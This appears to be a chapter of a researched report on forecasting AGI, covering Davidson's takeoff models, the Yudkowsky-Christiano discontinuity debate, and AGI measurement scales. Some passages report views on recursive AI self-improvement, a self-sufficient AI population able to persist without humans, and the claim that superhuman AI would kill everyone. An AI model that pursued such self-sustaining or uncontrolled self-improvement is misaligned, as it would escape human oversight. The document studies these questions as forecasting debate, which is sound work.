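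Davidson's forecasts for 2036 barely depend on the number of parts. Each column of the table uses a different first-trial probability for the one-part model, and he adjusts the models with more parts to give the same chance of AGI within 100 years as the one-part model.

| Number of parts | Starting from 1/1000 | Starting from 1/300 | Starting from 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5% | 4.2% | 12% |
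| Two | 2.1% | 5.4% | 14% |
| A hundred | 2.9% | 6.9% | 15% |

AGI with a hundred parts is more likely by 2036 than AGI with one because both have a fixed 25% chance of arriving in the century that began in 1956. Extra parts make success in the early decades very unlikely, so more of the 25% has to fall in the later decades, which include 2021 to 2036.

If Davidson had fixed the chance over 500 years instead of 100, and started from 1/1000 with a hundred parts, the forecast for 2036 would work out to about 0.1% rather than 2.9%. He mentions this as a way to get a very low forecast. It amounts to believing that AGI has so many independent parts that a century of work has almost no chance of completing them. He thinks that view deserves some weight but not confidence.

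### What the isolated person isn't told

The forecasts also stay close because the person in isolation gets only a yearly yes or no. From "no AGI yet", they can infer that at least one part is unfinished, but not how many are complete.

Davidson's forecast for the two-part case averages over how many parts are already complete, and the chance of AGI by 2036 depends heavily on that number. By the end of 2020, each part had a 64/163 chance of being complete, or 39%. Since AGI hasn't arrived, they can't both be complete, which leaves a 56% chance that one is and a 44% chance that neither is. If one part remains, the chance of finishing it by 2036 is 16/(100 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 8.9%. If both remain, the chance of finishing both is the square of that, 0.8%. Weighting these by 56% and 44% gives Davidson's 5.4%.

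Knowing whether one part is done would move the forecast to 8.9% if it is or 0.8% if it isn't, an elevenfold difference. The yearly messages don't include whether a part is done, because both situations count as "no".

Davidson also tries a sequential model, in which researchers have to complete the steps in order and can finish at most one a year. If there are ten steps, AGI is impossible for the first nine years. The formula above no longer applies, so he runs simulations, again keeping the chance of AGI over the first 100 years the same. The yearly chance stays low for longer than in the conjunctive model and then climbs higher. With ten steps, it overtakes the yearly chance in the one-part model after about fifty years, and from then on the two stay within a factor of about two of each other. Here too, the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps are left, and it could be only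 one.

Order matters in the sequential model because trials of each part begin only when the previous part is complete. Suppose researchers finished the second-to-last part in 2010, and the last part has a first-trial probability of 1/100. In the conjunctive model, trials of the last part began in 1956, so there were 64 failures by 2020 and the chance of completion by 2036 is 8.9%. In the sequential model, those trials began in 2010, so there were only ten failures and the chance is 16/(100 + 10 + 16 − 1), or 12.8%.

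### Counting the parts that remain

In an appendix, Davidson shows what the forecast would be if somebody did supply the count. He uses Laplace's rule, which has the generous first-trial probability of 1/2, and supposes that a known number of parts are still unfinished after 64 years. One unfinished part has a 16/81 chance of completion by 2036, or 20%. If two parts remain, and they are independent, the chance of finishing both is

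$$\frac{16}{81}\times\frac{16}{81} \approx 3.9\%$$

A third part multiplies this by 16/81 again. Over the hundred years to 2120, the chance for one part is 100/165, and the same multiplication applies:

| Parts still unfinished in 2020 | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance of AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

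Three unfinished parts are enough to bring the forecast for 2036 below 1%, even with such a generous first-trial probability. The long-range forecast falls much less, because researchers have a century to finish several hard parts.

The table also assumes that people have worked on every remaining part since 1956. That is doubtful for a part such as running a six-month project unsupervised, which nobody could seriously attempt with the programs of the 1960s. Davidson suggests, without modelling it, that people might have started on the remaining parts only about five years ago. In his three-part version, each part has a first-trial probability of 1/60. After five years of failure, each part has a 16/80, or 20%, chance of being done by 2036, and the chance that all three are done is 0.8%. That is about five times the 0.15% chance after 64 years of failure. The start date can also differ from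 part to part.

### When success on one part is evidence about the rest

Davidson gives an example that makes the independence assumption look doubtful. Suppose AGI has a thousand parts, and researchers have finished 997 of them. The model still gives a 0.8% chance of AGI by 2036, the same as if AGI had only three parts and none were finished. The 997 successes don't raise the estimate because, under independence, the only evidence about a part is its own record, and each of the last three has a long run of failures. Davidson calls the assumption aggressive and, elsewhere, "fairly unrealistic".

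If the parts share a common difficulty, progress on some of them changes the forecast for the rest. Suppose AGI has four parts, and AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each part has an 80% chance of completion in any given decade. If it is hard, each has a 20% chance. After one decade, three parts are complete and one isn't. The probability of that result is proportional to 0.8³ × 0.2, or 0.1024, if research is easy, and to 0.2³ × 0.8, or 0.0064, if it is hard. The probability that research is easy therefore rises from 50% to 94%, and the last part has a 76% chance of completion in the next decade.

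If none of the four parts is complete after the first decade, research is almost certainly hard, and each part has only a 20% chance of being completed in the next decade.

Suppose instead that each part has an even chance of being easy or hard, independently of the others. An unfinished part is then probably hard. Its chance of being finished in the next decade is 32%, whether or not the other three are finished.

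| State after the first decade | Shared difficulty | Independent parts |
|---|---|---|
| Three parts complete, one unfinished | 76% | 32% |
| No part complete | 20% | 32% |

(The percentages are the chance that researchers finish a given unfinished part in the next decade.)

The parts of AGI seem to share much of their difficulty, since a single method, training large neural networks on large amounts of data, has produced progress in language, vision and programming. But some parts are harder than others, and researchers tend to finish the easy ones first. The more the parts differ in difficulty, the less early successes should raise a forecast for the rest. For example, someone who has solved 997 of a thousand crossword clues is good at crosswords, but the last three clues are unusually hard for them.

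Davidson notes that independence matters even if only two of the thousand parts are roughly independent, since a one-part model is accurate only if all the parts rise and fall together. A forecaster needs to know how many separate obstacles are left, and can learn this from a count of completed parts only if someone has grouped the parts that share an obstacle.

Splitting AGI up doesn't remove the yes-or-no judgement either, because each part can have borderline cases. Davidson's parts are things like "automating teaching", and a system might teach algebra well to most pupils but fail with a frightened six-year-old. One remedy is to keep dividing until every part is too small to be half done. With thousands of tiny parts, the number completed behaves much like a score that rises smoothly.

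### The share of tasks that AI can automate

Two years after his first report, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built a model around such a score. He measures AI by the share of all cognitive tasks that it could readily automate. He defines a cognitive task as any part of someone's work that happens in the brain or that a person could do remotely, which includes a plumber diagnosing a leak but not turning the wrench. He defines AGI as a share of roughly 100% and asks how long AI will take to get there from 20%, a period he calls the takeoff.

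The model is a loop that repeats at each step in time:

1. Multiply the money spent on the largest training run by the amount of computation a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson calls the result effective compute.
2. Convert effective compute into a share of tasks. In his best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of tasks once a training run is equivalent to 10³² operations with the algorithms of 2020, and all of them at 10³⁶. The gap is a factor of 10,000.
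3. Work out how much the automated tasks add to economic output and to research on chips and algorithms.
4. Use the extra output and research to increase spending, cheapen computation and improve the algorithms, then return to the first step.

The third step is what makes progress accelerate. If AI takes over half the tasks in the economy, people can move to the other half. Twice as many people then work on each remaining task, so total output doubles, provided the AI systems at least match what people used to produce. It can more than double if the AI systems produce much more than people did, though the tasks that still need people limit the gain. With Davidson's guess about how tight that limit is, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by a factor between

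$$\frac{1}{1-x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

That is between 1.25 and about 2 for 20% of tasks, and between 2 and 8 for 50%. The same reasoning applies to AI research, which Davidson thinks will probably be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. When AI can do 20% of tasks overall, it might already do 40% of research tasks.

He also assumes that once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, companies and governments will "wake up" to its value and increase their investment faster.

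In the 2021 model, a year that ends with AI able to do 20% of all cognitive tasks counts as a failure and lowers the chance of AGI the following year. In the 2023 model, the same year brings AGI closer, because AI that can do 20% of the tasks helps to automate the rest. Davidson estimates that help from systems short of AGI brings the date forward by about six years. If the requirement for full automation stays at 10³⁶ operations, a wider gap between 20% and 100% therefore makes AGI arrive sooner, because AI starts to speed up research earlier. With a gap of six factors of ten instead of four, AI reaches 20% at 10³⁰ operations instead of 10³².

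### An arrival with a start, an end and a length

In the notation used earlier, *T*(*θ*) is the first year in which the best score reaches a threshold *θ*. Davidson's takeoff is the interval between two such years, and its length is

$$L = T(100\%) - T(20\%)$$

In a rough calculation, effective compute in the largest training run would grow tenfold about every two years without any help from AI, so a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. When Davidson models human investment in more detail, the estimate rises to about twelve years. Adding the effect of automation cuts it to about five.

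Since nearly every input is uncertain, he then ran 10,000 simulations with different values. The median length was about three years. His own estimates, after adjusting for things the model leaves out, have a similar middle and wider extremes:

| Chance that takeoff is shorter than this | Simulations | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
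| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The simulated figures assume that full automation comes before 2100.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares continuous AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one beside it but the slope is still much too steep to ski down. Progress can likewise be smooth and still take AI from modest usefulness to full automation in a few years.

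The choice of threshold matters more the longer the interval lasts. If it lasts three years, a forecaster who counts AGI from 50% of tasks and one who insists on 100% will disagree about the date by less than three years, which is a small difference in a forecast made decades ahead. If it lasts twenty years, they could disagree by nearly twenty years.

Forecasters can also use the simulations to answer yes-or-no questions without counting failures. The probability of reaching a threshold by a given date is the fraction of simulated histories in which the share of tasks has reached it by then. For example, AI could automate everything by about 2043 in half of the simulations. A forecaster who prefers a threshold of 80% can get a different date from the same simulations, whereas the 2021 model would need a new first-trial probability.

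The 2023 model has its own version of the failure update. Davidson discards inputs that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, or more than 5% of AI research, because he judged in 2023 that it couldn't. This is evidence about how much AI can automate, and it rules out many histories with a wide gap, since partial automation would have begun by then. The typical gap falls from 4 to 3.3 factors of ten. In this model, the lack of automation so far therefore makes the expected date later and the typical takeoff shorter.

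### What the list of tasks assumes

A share of tasks is meaningful only with a list of tasks and a weight for each. The full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned while doing it in 2020, divided by everything people earned that year. For example, an economy might consist of an accountant who earns $60,000 and spends half her time reconciling accounts, and a clerk who earns $30,000 and only enters data. Reconciling accounts has a weight of 30,000/90,000, or a third, and so does data entry. An AI system that does both has automated two thirds of the work. Caring for one's own children has no weight, because nobody is paid for it.

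The measure covers tasks rather than whole jobs, though the Astral Codex Ten post describes the starting point as AI that can do 20% of jobs. The difference is large, because AI could do a fifth of each person's work without being able to replace any employee.

"Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to their software and working methods within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they have done so. The report also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI may be able to write emails as well as people do, but it can automate email only if there are enough chips to write all the emails that people now write.

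Several of these choices can be challenged. The list of tasks is fixed as of 2020, but new tasks keep appearing in the economy, and AI will probably create some. Davidson acknowledges this. A fixed list does at least keep the end of the interval from moving. Economists make a similar compromise when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods.

The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, as he says. He rejects 5% because one success, such as self-driving vehicles, might account for most of that 5%, and 50% because AI would already have transformed the economy by then. The endpoint of "roughly 100%" is less arbitrary, but people could still disagree about the last few tasks.

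The report considers economic measures that don't require choosing a start and end. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This comparison needs no list of tasks. But AI may not affect economic statistics until long after it becomes capable, since regulation or a shortage of machinery can delay its use. Davidson therefore chose to track capability directly.

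### Disputes over the interval

The size of the gap is one of the most important inputs, and the evidence for it is thin. Comparing language models of different sizes suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Comparing brain size and intelligence among people, which Davidson does by "extrapolating heroically", suggests about two. He settles on four and considers anything from one to eight possible. A reader who gives the brain comparison no weight could reasonably choose a wider gap and get a longer interval.

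The total requirement for AGI matters even more. When Davidson lowers its median from about 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, the median takeoff shrinks from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date of full automation moves from 2043 to 2033 or 2034. He uses this link to argue against those who expect several decades of very valuable AI that falls short of AGI. In his view, systems that add trillions of dollars to the economy would attract huge investment and speed up research, which should close the remaining gap within about ten years unless AGI is extremely hard to train. The argument is persuasive if computing power is the main obstacle, but weaker if the last tasks need something money can't quickly buy, such as years of data on the outcomes of long projects.

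That possibility bears on the model's most basic assumption, that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI even with the methods of 2020. In the model, better algorithms only reduce that amount. If AGI instead needs a new idea, its arrival looks more like the success of a trial, and effective compute no longer converts smoothly into a share of tasks. Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a large jump near human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate happening at once. Mainly because of such jumps, his probability of a takeoff in under a year is about ten percentage points higher than the one from the simulations.

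Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The model has no delay between developing an AI system and using it, and it leaves out the work of gathering training data, so he expects takeoff to last about 30% longer in general. He also admits that his rules for how investment grows are makeshift. Epoch AI, whose staff programmed the 2023 model, released another, GATE, in 2025. It also links effective compute to the share of tasks automated, but it bases investment on what would pay off instead of fixing growth rates in advance. The date for AGI again depends on what share of tasks the user counts as AGI.

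A commenter on another copy of Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, called his model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test such models as severely as climate models, by challenging their core assumptions and comparing their predictions with what happens. Davidson has made it fairly easy to challenge his assumptions, since anyone can change the inputs in an online version of the model and see the result.

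Comparing the predictions with events is harder. The full report acknowledges that nobody can easily measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. To establish that takeoff had begun, somebody would have to list the tasks people were paid for in 2020, find out which ones AI could take over within a year at a profit, and check that there were enough chips to do so. Two careful people could do this, arrive at 12% and 25%, and disagree about whether takeoff had begun.

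## Whether AGI has a natural starting point, as the atomic bomb did

When the Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, everyone watching knew it had worked. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on their blog AI Snake Oil, contrasts AGI with the bomb. They argue that the bomb made sense as a goal because nobody could miss the explosion and because it affected the world at once, by helping to end the war and then reshaping world politics. In their view, nobody will see AGI arrive, because no level of capability has special significance, and they expect its effects to take decades. If they are right, a forecaster who asks each year whether AGI has happened yet will have no good answer in the years that matter most.

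### Known only in hindsight

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about effects on earlier technologies. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread because firms had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace however capable it becomes. They also reject, on related grounds, the idea of a critical point at which people lose control of AI. They distinguish a system's capability, which depends on its design, from its power, which depends on what people let it do.

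To show why nobody will see AGI arrive, they imagine a much more competent version of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that can search the web and use software tools. This version always finds the right page, and it can download and run any code it needs. Asked to play chess, it downloads a chess engine and plays at a superhuman level. Such a system would meet some definitions of AGI, but they think it would probably fail badly at many real jobs, and it couldn't learn a new skill from experience without retraining. People would disagree about how close it was to AGI because they would judge it with different jobs in mind.

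Narayanan and Kapoor argue that testing doesn't settle the matter either. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients, and no laboratory test of the system can establish whether they will. Benchmarks are easier to run, but they encourage companies to build systems that do little except pass them. The two conclude that people can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect.

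For a trial-based forecast, the slow spread of technology matters less than the possibility that people will recognize AGI's arrival only in hindsight. Davidson's definition depends on what programs can do and what they cost, so a system could count as AGI before any firm bought it. But suppose historians in 2045 agree that AGI arrived in 2031. A forecaster using the simplest version of Davidson's model would have recorded 2031 to 2034 as four more failures, and would still be forecasting an event that had already happened. The estimated chance for a single year would have fallen only from 1/374 to 1/378, so the forecaster would have no sign of the mistake.

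Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI might come to improve itself without limit, which could have sudden effects, and they want early warning of it. But they say definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility, since AGI could arrive without unlimited self-improvement, and vice versa.

### A missing ingredient

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, also draws on nuclear history but picks a different event. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published transcript, he responds to an essay in which Paul Christiano argues that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. Yudkowsky says this is true but may not mean much. He points to 1942, when physicists in a squash court at the University of Chicago piled up uranium and graphite until the pile could sustain a chain reaction. An hour earlier, he says, the pile was almost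 critical. He adds that the Wright brothers also built prototypes before their powered Flyer, but none of them was a Flyer that flew 80% slower.

Yudkowsky's main example is the chimpanzee. Chimps have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, by his estimate, but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Evolution selected human ancestors for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the resulting brain can also design nuclear power plants. Evolution can't have added many genes to get from an ape brain to a human one. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small addition can make a mind general across many fields, and that AI developers could find a similar addition by accident.

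This would be a threshold in AGI itself, because a system would either have the ingredient or lack it. Steven Byrnes takes a similar view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and cites the human brain as proof that it exists. For progress to be smooth, he argues, some obstacle would have to let the new kind of AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that obstacle would be.

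Many people suggest that the missing ingredient is the ability to keep learning. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, wrote at the start of 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. She thinks this explains why they do worse on long, open-ended projects even as they beat experts on one-off tasks. In the office example, the system of 2031 loses track of a six-month project. If one discovery gave it a memory that could handle such projects, it might go from doing 90% of office tasks to nearly all of them in a single release. But memory can also improve gradually. A system might remember a client's preferences for a week, then for a month, and still forget the reason for a past complaint.

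Christiano responds to the chimpanzee comparison by pointing out that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, and a trait can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. AI companies, he argues, are trying to make their systems useful, so if generality helps, they will build it in as early as they can, while it is still weak and expensive. He therefore expected poor coding assistants to come first and then improve gradually. Yudkowsky objects that this only shows how AI might differ from evolution, not that AI progress will be smooth.

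Coding assistants have since improved over many releases, much as Christiano expected. That counts in his favour, though Yudkowsky could reply that nobody has found the core yet. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* frames the disagreement as whether existing systems keep improving at their own pace or new kinds of system arrive that improve faster. Years of steady improvement can't rule out a new kind of system. *Continuity Assumptions* suggests that researchers' intuitions about this come from a lifetime of doing mathematics and science, so a few new observations seldom change their minds.

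### A chain reaction in AI research

Christiano also argued that before AI is great at improving itself, it will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered with two numbers from nuclear physics. In a pile, the multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If *k* is below one, a single neutron leads to a limited total:

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

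A 0.2% difference in *k* separates a pile where the reaction dies out from one where it keeps growing. At a *k* of 0.999, the reaction dies out after a total of 1,000 neutrons for each one at the start. At 1.001, the total has no limit, and after 10,000 generations there are about 22,000 neutrons for every one at the start and the number is still growing.

For AI, *k* would be how much further improvement each improvement produces without human help. When *k* is below one, people have to keep supplying ideas, but above one the process sustains itself. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, calls feedback loops a common cause of threshold effects. It adds that their case for the danger of superintelligence doesn't depend on thresholds.

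The formula also gives some reason to measure how close a threshold is. The total is 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, so anyone with a neutron counter can tell that a pile is getting close. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago took such readings as the pile grew and worked out roughly which layer would make it critical. A forecaster who only checked each evening whether the pile was critical would have recorded a series of failures. So even if AI research has a sharp threshold, tracking how much of the research still needs people may be better than counting the years in which some of it did.

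In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that the industry hadn't achieved full recursive self-improvement and that humans still selected the research goals. Anthropic was saying that its Claude models could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

Christiano also expects feedback, but without a point where it switches on. In his account, AI at some stage doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If the gaps kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into one year. With change that fast, the exact threshold would matter little, even though each step resembled the one before. When Christiano asked whether one could at least measure the pace of AI progress, Yudkowsky replied, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Someone who shares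 that doubt has little to extrapolate and may have to forecast yes-or-no outcomes instead.

The threshold here applies to AI research rather than to AGI. A system could be very good at designing neural networks but very bad at calming an angry customer. Passing the threshold also depends on factors outside the system, such as how many chips it has and how long each experiment takes. If AGI means a system that can do nearly all AI research, one of the definitions that Sarma and colleagues list, then having that ability is the same as being AGI, but the chain reaction is still an effect of the ability.

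### The last task that needs a person

Another jump may come when a job no longer needs people at all. Suppose a job consists of a hundred tasks that each take a person an hour, and AI does each task it has mastered in a thousandth of that time. With 98 tasks automated, the job takes a little over two hours, about 48 times faster than before. Automating the 99th task nearly doubles the speed-up, to 91 times. Automating the last one cuts the job to six minutes, a thousand times faster than before.

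Christiano thinks the real change will be more gradual, because by the time AI takes over the last task, people will be improving the result only modestly. A firm in a hurry would let AI do that task less well rather than wait until it could do it perfectly. This seems right where mistakes do little harm. Where a doctor or an engineer has to sign off the work, the last hour of human work could remain for years and then disappear when the rules change.

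Either way, the jump is an effect on the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect different occupations to automate most of their tasks at very different times, so there may be many such jumps and no single date.

### A population that can do without people

Cotra proposes a milestone that sounds more definite than AGI, which she calls a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems that, with their machines and infrastructure, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to repair power stations, run mines, make chips and build the robots that do this work. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

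This milestone describes the state of the world, so a highly capable AI system wouldn't be enough to reach it. If people still built the power stations by hand, the AI population might fail the test even though it could have learned to build them. Cotra counts this as an advantage because she expects companies to automate their supply chains as soon as they can, and anyone who expects otherwise has a real disagreement with her about the future. The milestone also reveals differences that the word "AGI" obscures, since she suspects that many people who say AGI already exists would find her forecast crazy.

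She also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are. The question of whether the AI systems could survive alone may have a definite answer then, but the only conclusive test would be to remove all the humans.

### How often technologies have jumped

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology to help judge whether AI might make one. Researchers collected likely examples, found measurements for each, and compared every new data point with the earlier trend. They expressed each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which they call a 95-year discontinuity.

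The researchers studied 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. Since some trends were uneven, the researchers also judged whether each jump was a clear break from the earlier trend. Twelve trends had a clear jump of a century or more, all caused by ten events. Because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. Chess programs showed no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018, although they overtook the best human players in that period.

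Nuclear weapons, one of the ten events, made about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, but they weren't clearly better than ordinary explosives on cost. The choice of measure also mattered for other technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for individual features of products, such as a ship's size, and 0.7 for everything else. None of the three trends meant to measure overall value, including cost, had a jump, though three is very few and such trends are hard to measure. The size of a jump also depends on the expected curve. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a steeper curve that fits the earlier data better.

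Some of the jumps happened when a gradually improving technology reached the minimum a task required. Ocean liners had been getting faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop across the Atlantic in 1919, about four times as fast as the record liner. Planes had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but their speed didn't make Atlantic crossings faster until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in the 1950s. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it must already be going extremely fast when it starts to coast. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could plausibly have predicted that jump.

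A forecast calculated from the study's averages depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Each trend had an average of 0.001 clear jumps per year that were worth a century or more of progress, so counting years as trials gives about a 1% chance of such a jump over ten years. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, so counting data points as trials gives about a 25% chance over twenty new data points, and AI companies can produce twenty new results in much less than ten years. A century of progress is also a very high threshold for AI, because a jump worth five years at its recent pace might be enough to take a system from a useful assistant to most people's idea of AGI.

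### Sudden scores from steady improvement

Researchers had a related argument about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks that small models couldn't do and larger ones could. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar sums until they had about 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), at which point scores rose sharply. Some readers took this to mean that larger models might acquire dangerous skills without warning.

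Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring made the gains look sudden. A test of addition usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they instead scored how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden rise became gradual. They also made ordinary image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains.

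Scoring doesn't seem to explain every sudden rise. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the score gave partial credit. These studies concern particular skills in models that are now old, so we can infer little from them about whether generality will arrive suddenly. But they show that a sudden rise in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the system.

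A task with 100 steps that must all be right reproduces the effect. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 100 steps | Longest task with at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 6 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 692 steps |

From each row to the next, the error rate falls to a tenth and the system can manage tasks about ten times as long. That progress is steady, but on the 100-step task the same system goes from hopeless to fairly dependable.

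The all-or-nothing score can be the right one. A client who needs a finished contract has little use for one with ten bad clauses, so for the client the improvement is sudden. A forecaster who requires 90% success on the task would record failures in the first two rows, although anyone who had measured single steps could have predicted the later success.

In real tasks, a system can notice a mistake and go back to fix it. If a system gets 90% of the steps in a 100-step task right and then learns to catch and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, its reliability per step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing the task rises from 0.003% to 37%. The ability to check its own work would then look like a missing ingredient, even though the system could have acquired it gradually.

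### When one outcome is enough

Grace's figures for explosives suggest that a yes-or-no event works well when its date is the same across a wide range of thresholds. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Any threshold for a new kind of explosive between 3 and 4,000 times TNT would therefore have been crossed in 1945. In the notation used earlier, *T*(*θ*) is constant over that range.

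If the best systems passed every reasonable threshold for AGI within a single trial, a forecaster could treat AGI as a single outcome, like the atomic bomb, even though the term is vague. In the office example, the systems take from 2030 to 2033 to pass them all, so the forecaster has to specify a threshold.

A missing ingredient could cause such a leap if it worked as soon as it arrived. A chain reaction in AI research could also cause one, if it ran fast enough and improved the systems at more than AI research. Automating the last human task and creating a self-sufficient AI population are less promising, because jobs will probably lose their last human task at different times and Cotra herself expects a period of doubt. Those events are better forecast by name. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, similarly advises anyone who expects AI to change the world abruptly to say which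 milestone would cause the change, such as fully automated AI research, and why.

Estimates of how likely the leap is depend on judgement. Anyone persuaded by Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees would think Davidson's 6% for a large jump near human level far too low. A forecaster who gives the leap a 10% chance can leave "AGI" undefined in those futures, but has to choose a threshold for the other 90%.

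## Scales that give AI systems levels or percentage scores

A forecaster needs a scale before choosing a threshold for AGI. The earlier example used an invented scale, the share of office tasks. Two of the best-known real scales come from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which sorts systems into levels, and a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which gives them percentage scores.

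### Levels based on human percentiles

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a grid meant to work like the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars. One axis is performance, how a system compares with people at a given task, according to the definition quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. The other is generality, the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance.

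*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the percentiles that separate the levels. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of skilled adults.

| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Some ability, short of level 2 |
| 2 | Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | 90th percentile |
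| 4 | Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than every human |

A general system has to meet the standard on most tasks, while a narrow one has to meet it only in its own field. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is rated Virtuoso as a narrow system. The general systems of about 2024 reached only Emerging, a level so broad that a system could go from barely useful to the 49th percentile without leaving it. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces the grid, warns that the placement of example systems is approximate.

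Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in using several levels, because it is harder to move the goalposts when there is more than one. But there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or their tests, so a company that builds the AI systems can revise them at its discretion.

DeepMind has since published a more detailed plan, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Testers would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then report the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. They would keep the tasks private so that nobody could train a system on the answers, and have outsiders audit the results. The plan does not include an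 overall score. Its only profiles are of hypothetical systems, and good tests of attention, learning and social cognition were still largely missing in March 2026.

The comparison group also changed, from skilled adults in 2023 to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education in 2026. A system that translates Portuguese contracts as well as the median professional translator is at the 50th percentile of the skilled group, but it would probably be above the 99th percentile of an American sample, because few Americans can translate such contracts at all. Two forecasters who both write "50th percentile" could therefore be predicting very different events.

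### Ten domains worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* puts AGI at 100%, the level of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems in ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each domain is worth ten points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus get two points each.

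The group describes tasks and gives examples, such as recalling the ending of a story from the day before, rather than setting a fixed exam. Anyone can then grade a system by hand with the best tests available. The group accepts that different graders may reach different totals and leaves readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

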